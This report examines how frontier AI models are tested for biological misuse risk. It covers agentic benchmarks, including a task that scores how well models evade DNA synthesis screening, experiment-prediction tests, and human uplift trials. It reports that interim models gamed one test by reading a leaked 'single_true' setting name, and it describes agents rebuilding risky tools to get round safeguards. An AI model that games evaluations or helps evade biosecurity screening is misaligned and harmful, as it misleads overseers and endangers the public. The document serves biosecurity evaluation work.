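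The public would then have to trust the body instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the body has the expertise and no stake in the result. But an attestation covers only what the body examined, which excludes any tests the developer never disclosed to it. Confirming that a developer described its test accurately is also much easier than confirming that the test measures danger, and a short statement in a report may not make clear which one the body confirmed.

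Outside testing is the strongest check, because the evaluator produces its own results. Frontier Model Forum (2025) agrees that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves companies considerable discretion. Sharing a test adds another check, because two parties can run the same questions. Excluding refusals, Astra scored about 60 percent on the VCT in OpenAI's testing and 58 percent in SecureBio's testing of a pre-release version. OpenAI could not easily understate the model's score by much without the difference showing. Anyone can use SecureBio's dashboard to make this comparison for other models.

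Matching scores don't show that the answer key is right, since both parties use the same key. SecureBio also wrote the questions it grades, so part of Chowdhury's objection applies to it too. Its incentives are different, because it doesn't sell the models and gains nothing obvious from a low score. If anything, an organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks might favour tests that make models look dangerous.

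SecureBio is not fully independent of the companies either. It receives grants from the Forum and income from licensing its tests, and it has supplied several developers with training data and with lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their models' training text. This work probably improves safety, but it means SecureBio may test models it helped make safer. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account, but doesn't show whether the ties affected a result.

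Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI told SecureBio which version of GPT-5.6 Sol represented the planned release, and SecureBio's report relies on that statement. A developer could make such a statement checkable by publishing a hash of the version it gave the evaluator. A government inspector could later compare that hash with the released model's. Even a harmless change would produce a different hash, so the developer would also have to explain what it changed after the test.

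## Tests of agents and of biological design

Evaluators can no longer use SecureBio's question sets to show that a leading model has less knowledge than a virologist, and no question set shows whether a model can do the work. Carrying out a procedure takes many steps, while answering a question about it takes one, and a single mistake can ruin everything after it. A model that got each of nine steps right 90 percent of the time and never detected its mistakes would complete the whole job only 39 percent of the time.

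Evaluators have therefore begun to give models tasks as well as questions. They connect a model to tools such as a programming environment, a web browser and biology software, then let it work until it submits a result. A model that works this way is called an agent. The evaluators grade what it produces, such as a file of DNA sequences or a working program. Almost all of this work is in silico, meaning it is done on a computer rather than in a wet lab.

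### Three tasks with DNA

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's test of practical work with DNA. It has three tasks:

- **Fragment design.** The agent receives a long DNA sequence and designs shorter pieces that a commercial supplier could make and that would join up into the original.
- **Liquid-handling robot.** The agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot measure, mix and heat the ingredients for joining pieces of DNA.
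- **Screening evasion.** This measures whether an agent could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders.

The agents can write and run code in all three tasks, and in the robot task they can also try their program in the manufacturer's simulator. Software checks each submission against fixed criteria, such as whether the robot would transfer the right volumes, and gives partial credit for each one the submission meets. Liu and colleagues prefer software to human or model graders because it is fast and anyone who repeats the grading gets the same result.

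For an expert baseline, the researchers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, and at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two in Python programming. The experts had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each completed task and could not use AI. They worked 175 hours in total. The table shows average scores for the experts and four of the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1 and excluding refusals.

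| | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00, but refused over half | refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. On the screening evasion task, this can only be true of the models that attempted it. Three of the eight models refused every time, and a fourth refused more than 90 percent of the time.

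The median expert was also very easy to beat. In fragment design, a perfect score beat only 11 of the 12 experts, so one expert must have had a perfect score too. A model that scored 0.76 also beat 11 experts, while Kimi K2.5, with 0.75, beat seven, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. Those five scores add up to 4.0, enough to produce the group's average of 0.33. The other seven experts must have scored zero or very close to it, so a model could beat the median by meeting a single criterion. By the same reasoning, the lower seven of the 13 experts in screening evasion averaged no more than about 0.04.

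Most of these biologists could probably design DNA fragments. Liu and colleagues note that an expert would normally use a dedicated design website or work by hand, whereas ABC-Bench required a program. Several experts made coding errors, and Liu and colleagues suggest letting future participants use their usual tools. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. The baseline therefore reflects biologists' programming under time pressure at least as much as their skill with DNA.

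Comparing models with the best expert is more informative. The best expert equalled the best model in fragment design, but in screening evasion Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat all 13 experts, the best of whom scored somewhere between 0.57 and 0.78. SecureBio considers the screening evasion comparison more relevant to biosecurity, because no published procedure covers that task and programming skill matters less. Models did worse on it than on the two well-documented tasks, and SecureBio takes this as a sign that they are better at applying established methods than at inventing new ones. That is plausible, but with only three tasks, the scores could also be lower because the task was harder.

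SecureBio reports that the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but did not set a record on any. Its mistakes included wrong indentation in Python scripts, a kind of error that Liu and colleagues had corrected for the human experts before scoring them. If SecureBio did not correct the model's errors, the model's scores slightly understate its lead over the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol also performed strongly on ABC-Bench.

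### Agents that operate biological AI tools

Biological AI tools are models trained on sequences or structures, for example to predict or design proteins. Many have no simple interface, so a user has to choose settings, format data and fix errors. A language-model agent could do this for someone who isn't trained to use the tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* introduced a SecureBio test of how well agents can use these tools to redesign a protein in a dual-use workflow.

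ABLE has nine tasks. In the first, the agent gets a broad goal and access to web search, and must plan the whole workflow. The other eight are steps in such a workflow, including finding a protein's structure in a public database, choosing a design tool, running it and ranking the results. A language model grades the plan against a rubric. For most of the other steps, SecureBio compares the agent's work with a reference answer, such as the correct database entry or a list of suitable tools.

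Only three of the nine tasks have an expert baseline: writing the plan, generating designs and ranking finished ones. GPT-5.5 has no refusal-free score for the plan to compare with the experts'. On tasks where runs remained after SecureBio excluded refusals, GPT-5.5 was on par with other leading models, but SecureBio warned against drawing conclusions from so few runs. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results of any model on every ABLE task it did not refuse. OpenAI reports that the two tested versions of Astra were the first models to produce "designable" proteins within the time and computing limits of SecureBio's protein-design task. A protein is usually called designable if software predicts that it will fold into the intended shape.

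Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They tested seven models, four closed and three open-weight, first on choosing a tool. Of the 61 questions, 32 asked for a tool with a certain function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a design goal that carried some risk. The agents answered each question in two formats, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once by naming a tool themselves, and could search the web in both.

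On the plain questions, six of the seven models scored above 80 percent with the list and slightly lower without it. The list is long enough that guessing would rarely succeed, and the small difference between formats suggests that the models didn't rely on the list much. On the questions with a design goal, scores fell to between roughly 30 and 70 percent. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so some of the remaining gap could be because the design questions were harder.

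Agents then had to operate two tools. With EVEscape, which predicts how mutations help viruses escape antibodies, they had to reproduce calculations from the tool's published paper. With ESM3, which designs proteins, they had to produce a version of a known protein with at least a tenth of its sequence changed. The agents made ten attempts at each version of each task. Most models that attempted the tasks could do them, though rarely every time, and many failures came from a single data-handling mistake. Grok 4.3 often gave up on ESM3 because its computer had no graphics processor, even though it had been told in the instructions that none was needed.

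Lee and colleagues wrote prompts at several levels of detail to imitate users with more or less knowledge of biology. They expected more detail to improve the results, and it did when the agents redesigned green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that glows, but it made the results worse on an influenza protein. An expert may therefore find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. A person who checked the agent's work and asked follow-up questions might fix many of the errors, so these fully autonomous tests may understate what a user and an agent could do together.

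### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

An agent may also be able to build a tool that its user can't obtain. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that coding agents could help people circumvent safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological AI tools. If an agent can rebuild a risky tool from a published paper, the developer gets less protection from keeping the tool private.

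SecureBio's ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can independently reproduce a biological AI tool when given the scientific paper on it. The score is the share of the original tool's published performance that the copy achieves. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82 percent, matching or modestly exceeding every other model SecureBio had tested by then.

The significance of the 82 percent figure depends on how well a trivial method would do. If a published tool sorts proteins into two equally common groups with 90 percent accuracy, random guessing would be right half the time and so recover 56 percent of the published performance. A result of 82 percent would mean much more for a tool on which guessing would score zero.

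OpenAI's card gives 83 percent for Astra's helpful-only version and 69 percent for Sol on the same six tasks, a gain of 14 points. This is a better guide to progress than comparing Astra's score with Sol's other figure of 82 percent, which may come from a different set of tasks or a different version of the model. Neither the card nor SecureBio's summary explains why Sol's two figures differ.

### Predicting the results of experiments

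OpenAI's highest biological risk level, Critical, concerns helping experts develop new threats and doing work without human involvement. OpenAI uses four tests for this level, and in each one the model has to predict laboratory measurements it hasn't seen. Three are new and use unpublished data, which makes contamination unlikely.

The fourth test, which OpenAI has kept from earlier cards, comes from Dyno Therapeutics and concerns the protein shell of AAV (adeno-associated virus), a virus researchers use to deliver genes into cells. The model gets 5,000 shell variants with measurements of how well each one packages, then predicts the results for another 1,100. It can write code and search the web. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if its order is random.

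Velocity Bio measured the effects of 411 single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, under different conditions. The model is given about half the results and predicts the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the results that they explain. Always predicting the average would score about 0.

The coronavirus test uses measurements of how well the surface proteins of three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells. The cells carried versions of ACE2, the receptor protein these viruses may use, from 35 mammals. Academic researchers made the measurements with altered viruses that cannot reproduce. The model predicts and ranks the results it hasn't seen, and OpenAI combines its performance into one score.

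The last test uses data on phages, viruses that infect bacteria, as they evolve alongside plasmids, small rings of DNA inside the bacteria. Researchers sequenced both every day for 30 days. At each checkpoint, the model is given the data so far and estimates how likely each possible mutation is to appear next. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the mutations that appeared, so lower is better.

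| Test | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | 0.528 | not reported | 0.600 |
| SHP2 function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra stayed on the safe side of all four warning lines. It came closest on AAV, but its predecessor had already scored 0.529 there, and a simple method based on an open-weight protein model scores 0.288. On SHP2, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30. The phage scores are harder to interpret. If they are averages per mutation with natural logarithms, the helpful-only version typically assigned a probability of about 1 in 290,000 to a mutation that appeared. Reaching the warning line would take a probability of about 1 in 12,000, which is about 24 times as high.

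OpenAI argues that low scores on the SHP2 test may indicate limited Critical capability, because designing something new is less constrained than predicting missing measurements for a well-studied protein. Using an easier test to rule out a harder skill is reasonable here only if a designer needs such predictions. An expert with a large laboratory could make up for poor predictions by testing more candidates.

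The warning lines are tentative. OpenAI set the lines for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. For the phage test, it also used a statistical baseline built from mutations in other experimental lines. OpenAI reports no human scores on any of the four tests, so a score below the warning line doesn't show that a model predicts worse than a specialist.

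Anthropic's results from another test with Dyno Therapeutics do include a human comparison. The test requires a model to work out what a biological sequence does from the sequence itself. *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists in machine learning for biology on average. It didn't consistently reach the 90th percentile, but it was the first model to come close to the leading experts.

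OpenAI's flagship model falls short of a threshold that experts chose, while an Anthropic model beats most of the specialists in the comparison. These findings are compatible because the models and tasks differ, and OpenAI's threshold may be well above the level of a typical specialist. Dyno Therapeutics could check this by giving the AAV task to the same kind of specialists. If most of them scored 0.4, a threshold of 0.6 would be very demanding. If most scored 0.7, a model could reach OpenAI's threshold for concern long before it outperformed many specialists.

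### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI has replaced two older tests of biological design. In the first, a model had to identify which of five similar proteins, all designed to attach to the same spot on a target, actually did so. Exactly one protein in each group worked in laboratory tests, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. The warning line was 30 percent.

OpenAI found that some interim versions of its model had worked out the number of correct proteins from the name of a setting in the test software, which included the words "single_true". The leak made guessing much easier. Five proteins can form 31 non-empty sets, so a model that chose a set at random would be right about 3 percent of the time. A model that knew only one protein was correct would be right 20 percent of the time without any knowledge of biochemistry, which is two thirds of the way to the warning line.

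Astra scored 0.0 percent on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. Astra's score is below random guessing, which suggests that it consistently chose the wrong number of proteins. It may have accepted several in each group of five, because the structure-prediction program AlphaFold 2 had rated them all as likely to bind. In that case, the score is weak evidence of whether Astra could pick the best candidate.

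In the second retired test, models designed DNA sequences to attract transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. OpenAI compared the designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, in 550 tasks. Astra won 62 of them (11.27 percent), far below the warning line of 90 percent. But the winner of each task was the design that another AI model, BPNet, predicted would bind more strongly, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory. OpenAI was concerned that a model could raise its score by copying BPNet's mistakes, and that this would become harder to distinguish from real progress. The new tests avoid this problem because a physical experiment has already determined each answer.

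### Refusals and laboratory checks

Refusals also left gaps in RAND's results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 declined every attempt at RAND's EVEscape task with a protein from Lassa virus, which causes a severe fever. The open-weight models rarely declined and did well on many of RAND's tasks, but Lee and colleagues could not tell how much better the two closed models would have done if they had not refused. RAND used the models that paying customers get, so its study is better evidence of what ordinary access allows than of what the strongest models can do.

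Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria of its advanced screening-evasion task. But SecureBio's experts had concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

SecureBio checked one of its computer tasks in a laboratory. It had OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a leading model in mid-2025, write programs for a real liquid-handling robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a standard DNA-joining kit, photographs of the robot and the contents of each container. When a program failed to start, the assistant passed the error message back, and the model usually fixed the problem on its next try. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

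The model did better with the real robot than in the simulator, where it didn't always check its own programs. So a computer test can understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it. But three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 percent. The kit also supplied the DNA, so the experiment shows that the model's robot programs worked, but it doesn't show whether DNA fragments the model designed would have joined up.

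There is less evidence that proteins designed by agents work. RAND did not make any of its agents' designs in a laboratory. It examined three versions of green fluorescent protein that software predicted would have nearly the same barrel shape as the original. Of 17 amino acids that Lee and colleagues had identified as critical to the protein's function, only two were the same in all three designs. A protein can keep its overall shape but lose the few parts that make it glow, and a score based on shape alone would not reflect that loss.

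The share of working designs determines how much laboratory work an agent saves. If one design in 100 worked, a researcher would have to test about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If one in ten worked, 29 would be enough. None of these tests measures that share for agents' designs. Evaluators could measure it safely by making a few dozen of the agents' designs for green fluorescent protein and counting how many glow.

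## Whether high scores mean more help for people

A test score shows what a model can do by itself. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would also have to ask it useful questions, recognise its bad answers and put the good ones into practice. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Researchers measure it in trials with human participants, and the results so far depend heavily on the task. Novices with models did far better on exam questions than novices without them, but in the largest laboratory trial, those with models were no more likely to finish the work.

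### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and give them the same task and time limit. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Assigning people to groups at random makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more able than the other. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from.

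The control group addresses the old objection that models only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio describes a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting everything in one answer to a typed question and having to hunt for the pieces and probably failing. A trial can measure the size of that difference.

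The simplest summary is the ratio of the two groups' success rates. If 50 of 100 people succeed without a model and 75 of 100 succeed with one, the ratio is 1.5. Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so here they rise from 1 to 3, and the odds ratio is 3. The two measures are close when success is rare but can differ widely when success is common.

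A ratio of 1 means models made no difference. If the 95 percent interval around a result includes 1, the trial hasn't shown that models help, but if the interval is wide, the effect could still be large. The control group's score also limits the ratio, because nobody can score above full marks.

### Novices answering questions

Zhang and colleagues published their trial in February 2026. Most of them work at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The trial's 57 novices worked in two groups on eight sets of tasks.

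Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. Each typically did one long coding or design task, with or without models, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models could switch between several of the best ones available in mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

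In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 17 percent for novices with models and about 5 percent for controls, a ratio of 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. For controls at 5 percent, the interval corresponds to 12 to 27 percent accuracy with models, so even the low end is more than double the controls' accuracy.

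On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, compared with 22 percent for the virologists. Novices with models also beat the experts on the human pathogen test (HPCT), but not on the molecular biology test (MBCT), where they scored 25.3 percent and the experts 32.5 percent. The fivefold increase on the VCT overstates the improvement because the scoring is strict. Based on the estimate with seven statements per question, the novices' accuracy per statement rose from about 65 percent to about 83 percent, which is still a big improvement.

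Models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. The standalone models scored 49.2 percent on the MBCT, nearly twice what novices scored with models, and 60.5 percent on LAB-Bench, where the novices scored 42.2 percent. Many participants would have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

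Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception: novices using models scored 27.8 percent, and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. But this was one of the two exams whose questions some participants had found online, so the exception is weak evidence.

Deferring to a model works well in an exam, where a wrong answer loses one mark, but it is riskier in a laboratory. The novices were also poor judges of when they were right. When participants with models said they were 100 percent confident, they were correct about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for fully confident controls.

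On a long virology design task, the participants with models scored 53.4 percent and the controls 58.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect this is why models didn't help. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding information rather than reasoning about it. But the task was also flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

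The trial's main weakness is that six of its eight task sets depend on the same ten people. Alternating between conditions helps because it allows each person's results to be compared with their own, but ten people are a small sample of those who might use a model. Some participants had also worked on prompting or testing language models, which most novices have not. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. None of these problems seems large enough to account for the whole gap between 5 and 28 percent on the VCT, but they make the exact ratio uncertain.

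### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an organiser of a laboratory trial asks whether a novice could use AI to do wet-lab work otherwise beyond them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial tested this on 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most of the research team work at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the trial's two funders, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

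Participants had at most two weeks of previous laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to the group with models and 76 to the internet group. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive in culture, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. The cell culture, DNA and virus tasks made up the core sequence.

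The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, so participants had to work out the method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The group with models could use the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block risky biology questions. Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them, so the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

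Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost identical.

Models seemed to help most with cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the model group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.025. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from models. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues also compared several tasks, so one result near the cut-off isn't surprising and is suggestive at best.

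Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend. The group with AI access was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps aren't independent, since someone who is ahead at one step is likely to be ahead at the next.

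The main result is not proof that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, a ratio of 2.25. The actual rates were far lower, but the trial's interval still includes that ratio.

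In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An uplift that large is very unlikely for these novices with mid-2025 models, because both the planned analysis and the pooled one put the upper limit at 2.62-fold.

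### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Some people took the poor results of the novices with models as confirmation that laboratory skill can't be learned from text, while others thought the models had not been good enough. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

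A team from SecureBio and RAND then went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and find a suitable method for joining them. Someone can do this part entirely at a computer, so it should have suited the models well.

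The original analysis suggested that it had. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 asked for the correct pieces, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. However, many of the 56 had also asked for several extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted based on the pieces each person used in their last attempt.

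| What happened to the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 12 in 29 (41 percent) rather than 12 in 56 (21 percent). If all 60 people who requested materials had had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made the correct DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because the people with workable plans may also have been more careful at the bench.

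The recount weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the only barrier, but it doesn't show that this barrier was small, since more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. The models may not have caused all 31 unworkable plans, because some participants may have asked poor questions or ignored correct advice. The recount also covers only the model group. The internet group succeeded slightly more often on the DNA task, the only one of the five tasks where it did, so it would be useful to know how many people in that group had a workable plan. A higher number than in the model group would mean that the models did some harm, while a similar number would mean that they didn't help.

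Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and cope much better with badly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. That seems likely for the DNA task, where more people failed because of bad plans than because of bad bench work. But nobody has yet shown that better advice from a model leads to more finished experiments.

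### Trained biologists writing protocols

Anthropic has run trials with people who already know biology, but had them work on paper rather than in a lab. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a virus-reconstruction task for participants with PhD-level training. Participants with access to the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a further comparison with 33 participants, also at PhD level. The group with models averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the internet-only group averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable. A protocol can earn most of the marks and still contain one mistake that would make it fail.

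The ratio in the later trial is about 1.7, lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A different task or a stronger control group could easily lower the ratio, so the drop doesn't mean that newer models help less. The controls scored 0.37, so even a perfect score in the group with models would have given a ratio of only 2.7. The gap between the groups is more informative here. The controls missed 63 percent of the marks and the group with models missed 36 percent, so models removed about 43 percent of the shortfall.

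A developer ran these trials on its own models, but they are some of the only evidence on trained people. OpenAI ran an earlier trial in January 2024 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old, but the pattern is compatible with trained people benefiting more from a model.

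### Why the results differ

| Participants and task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 novices, all computer-based tasks | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 |
| 10 novices, VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| 153 novices, core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| 153 novices, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| 33 PhD-level biologists, written protocols | 37% | 64% | 1.7 |

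Novices gained a lot on the VCT but little in the laboratory. The age of the models can't explain this gap, because both trials used models from mid-2025, including some of the same ones. Anthropic's later trial used newer models, but its participants also had training and did a written task, and any of these three differences could account for its result.

The manual skill that laboratory work requires only partly explains the gap between models' exam scores and the help they give people. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people are supposed to learn from a teacher. Yet more than half the novices managed it without a model, far more than the researchers had expected, and this was also where models seemed to help most. Models helped least with joining DNA, where much of the difficulty was in the computer work. Participants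 could easily get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from a model, but for the DNA task they needed it to analyse sequences, and it often made mistakes.

Exams such as the VCT also describe the problem for the model in expert language. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice the problem and then describe or photograph it well enough for a model to help. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what the hands should be doing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. It criticizes existing tests for often using images selected for publication, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new test should better measure whether a model can interpret messy results,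 but like the VCT, it doesn't involve a human user.

User skill probably matters, but the evidence is mixed. Novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or which answers to distrust. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using models, which may have been too little. But participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. If inexperience with models had been the main problem, one might expect practice to have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

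The choice of outcome has a large effect too. The core sequence consists of three tasks. If models made people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at each task, independently of the others, people would be almost twice as likely to complete all three (1.25³ = 1.95). A long sequence can therefore magnify a small benefit. But it also makes success too rare for a trial of 153 people to measure that benefit, and bad advice from models on one task can cancel the benefit on the others.

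### The dispute over hands-on skill and supplies

Sceptics of AI biorisk have argued for years that lack of information was never the main obstacle. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, people learn biology through a kind of apprenticeship, more as they would plumbing or surgery than other sciences, by failing repeatedly under someone with years of experience. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that putting genetic material into cells does not guarantee getting a virus out. Protocols also need adjusting to local equipment, ingredients and even water, so correct instructions may fail in a different laboratory.

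The wet-lab trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with cells, DNA and other materials in stock. They did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simplified, and didn't have to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that their participants could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project without more help. With those parts included, the success rate would have been lower than 5 or 6 percent in both groups. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because a model can help someone plan a laboratory but can't supply the money, the space or a supplier's trust.

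Sceptics don't all agree on whether supplies are a barrier. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, argues that access to materials and technology is not what holds people back. Biological equipment is dual-use and on general sale, unlike much of what a nuclear programme needs. In her view, the real difficulty is tacit knowledge and passing it on, so the availability of equipment doesn't make the weapons easy to make. If she is right, trials that give participants a stocked laboratory remove only the smaller obstacle, which makes their results more relevant.

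The main reply to the sceptics is that these limits apply much less to trained people. A working biologist already has bench skills, a laboratory, ordinary suppliers and colleagues to ask, and is also better placed to notice a model's wrong answers, which caused much of the novices' difficulty. Critics of the wet-lab trial have therefore argued that novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure, because models will make experts dangerous first.

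This reply is strong, but trained biologists are far fewer than novices and have less to learn from a model, so their uplift could be smaller even if they end up more capable. It is also unclear how much models help them in laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The sceptics would predict roughly this result, even for people who have the skills.

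Richard Moulange goes further in an interview with 80,000 Hours that includes a section headed "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". He points out that scientists used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that these viruses worked better in the laboratory than the best natural ones. This is impressive evidence of what models add to design. But trained researchers built and tested the viruses, so the example supports the worry about experts much more than any claim that novices no longer need bench skills.

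Whether higher scores mean more help depends mainly on how often projects fail even with good advice. The transcripts give a first estimate for one task, in which at least 59 percent of novices with a workable plan didn't succeed in the time they had. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for trained biologists, or any wet-lab trial of how much models help them.

### What a trial with current models would have to show

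Repeating the wet-lab trial with 2026 models would be the most direct way to find out whether better advice leads to more finished work, but a simple repeat would have the same statistical problem, because so few people finish the core sequence. If 6.6 percent of controls finish it and models double that rate, a trial needs about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test. If the main outcome were instead a milestone that about 30 percent of controls reach, detecting a doubling would take about 30 people per group. The core sequence could then be a secondary outcome, since it is closer to what people worry about.

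A third group with a mid-2025 model would help as well. The internet-only condition becomes less realistic every year, because researchers have to block the AI summaries that search engines now show everyone. Comparing old and new models within the same trial would also show directly whether a year of progress on tests like the VCT makes any difference in laboratory work. If a new trial were compared with the old one instead, differences in the participants and the laboratory could also affect the results.

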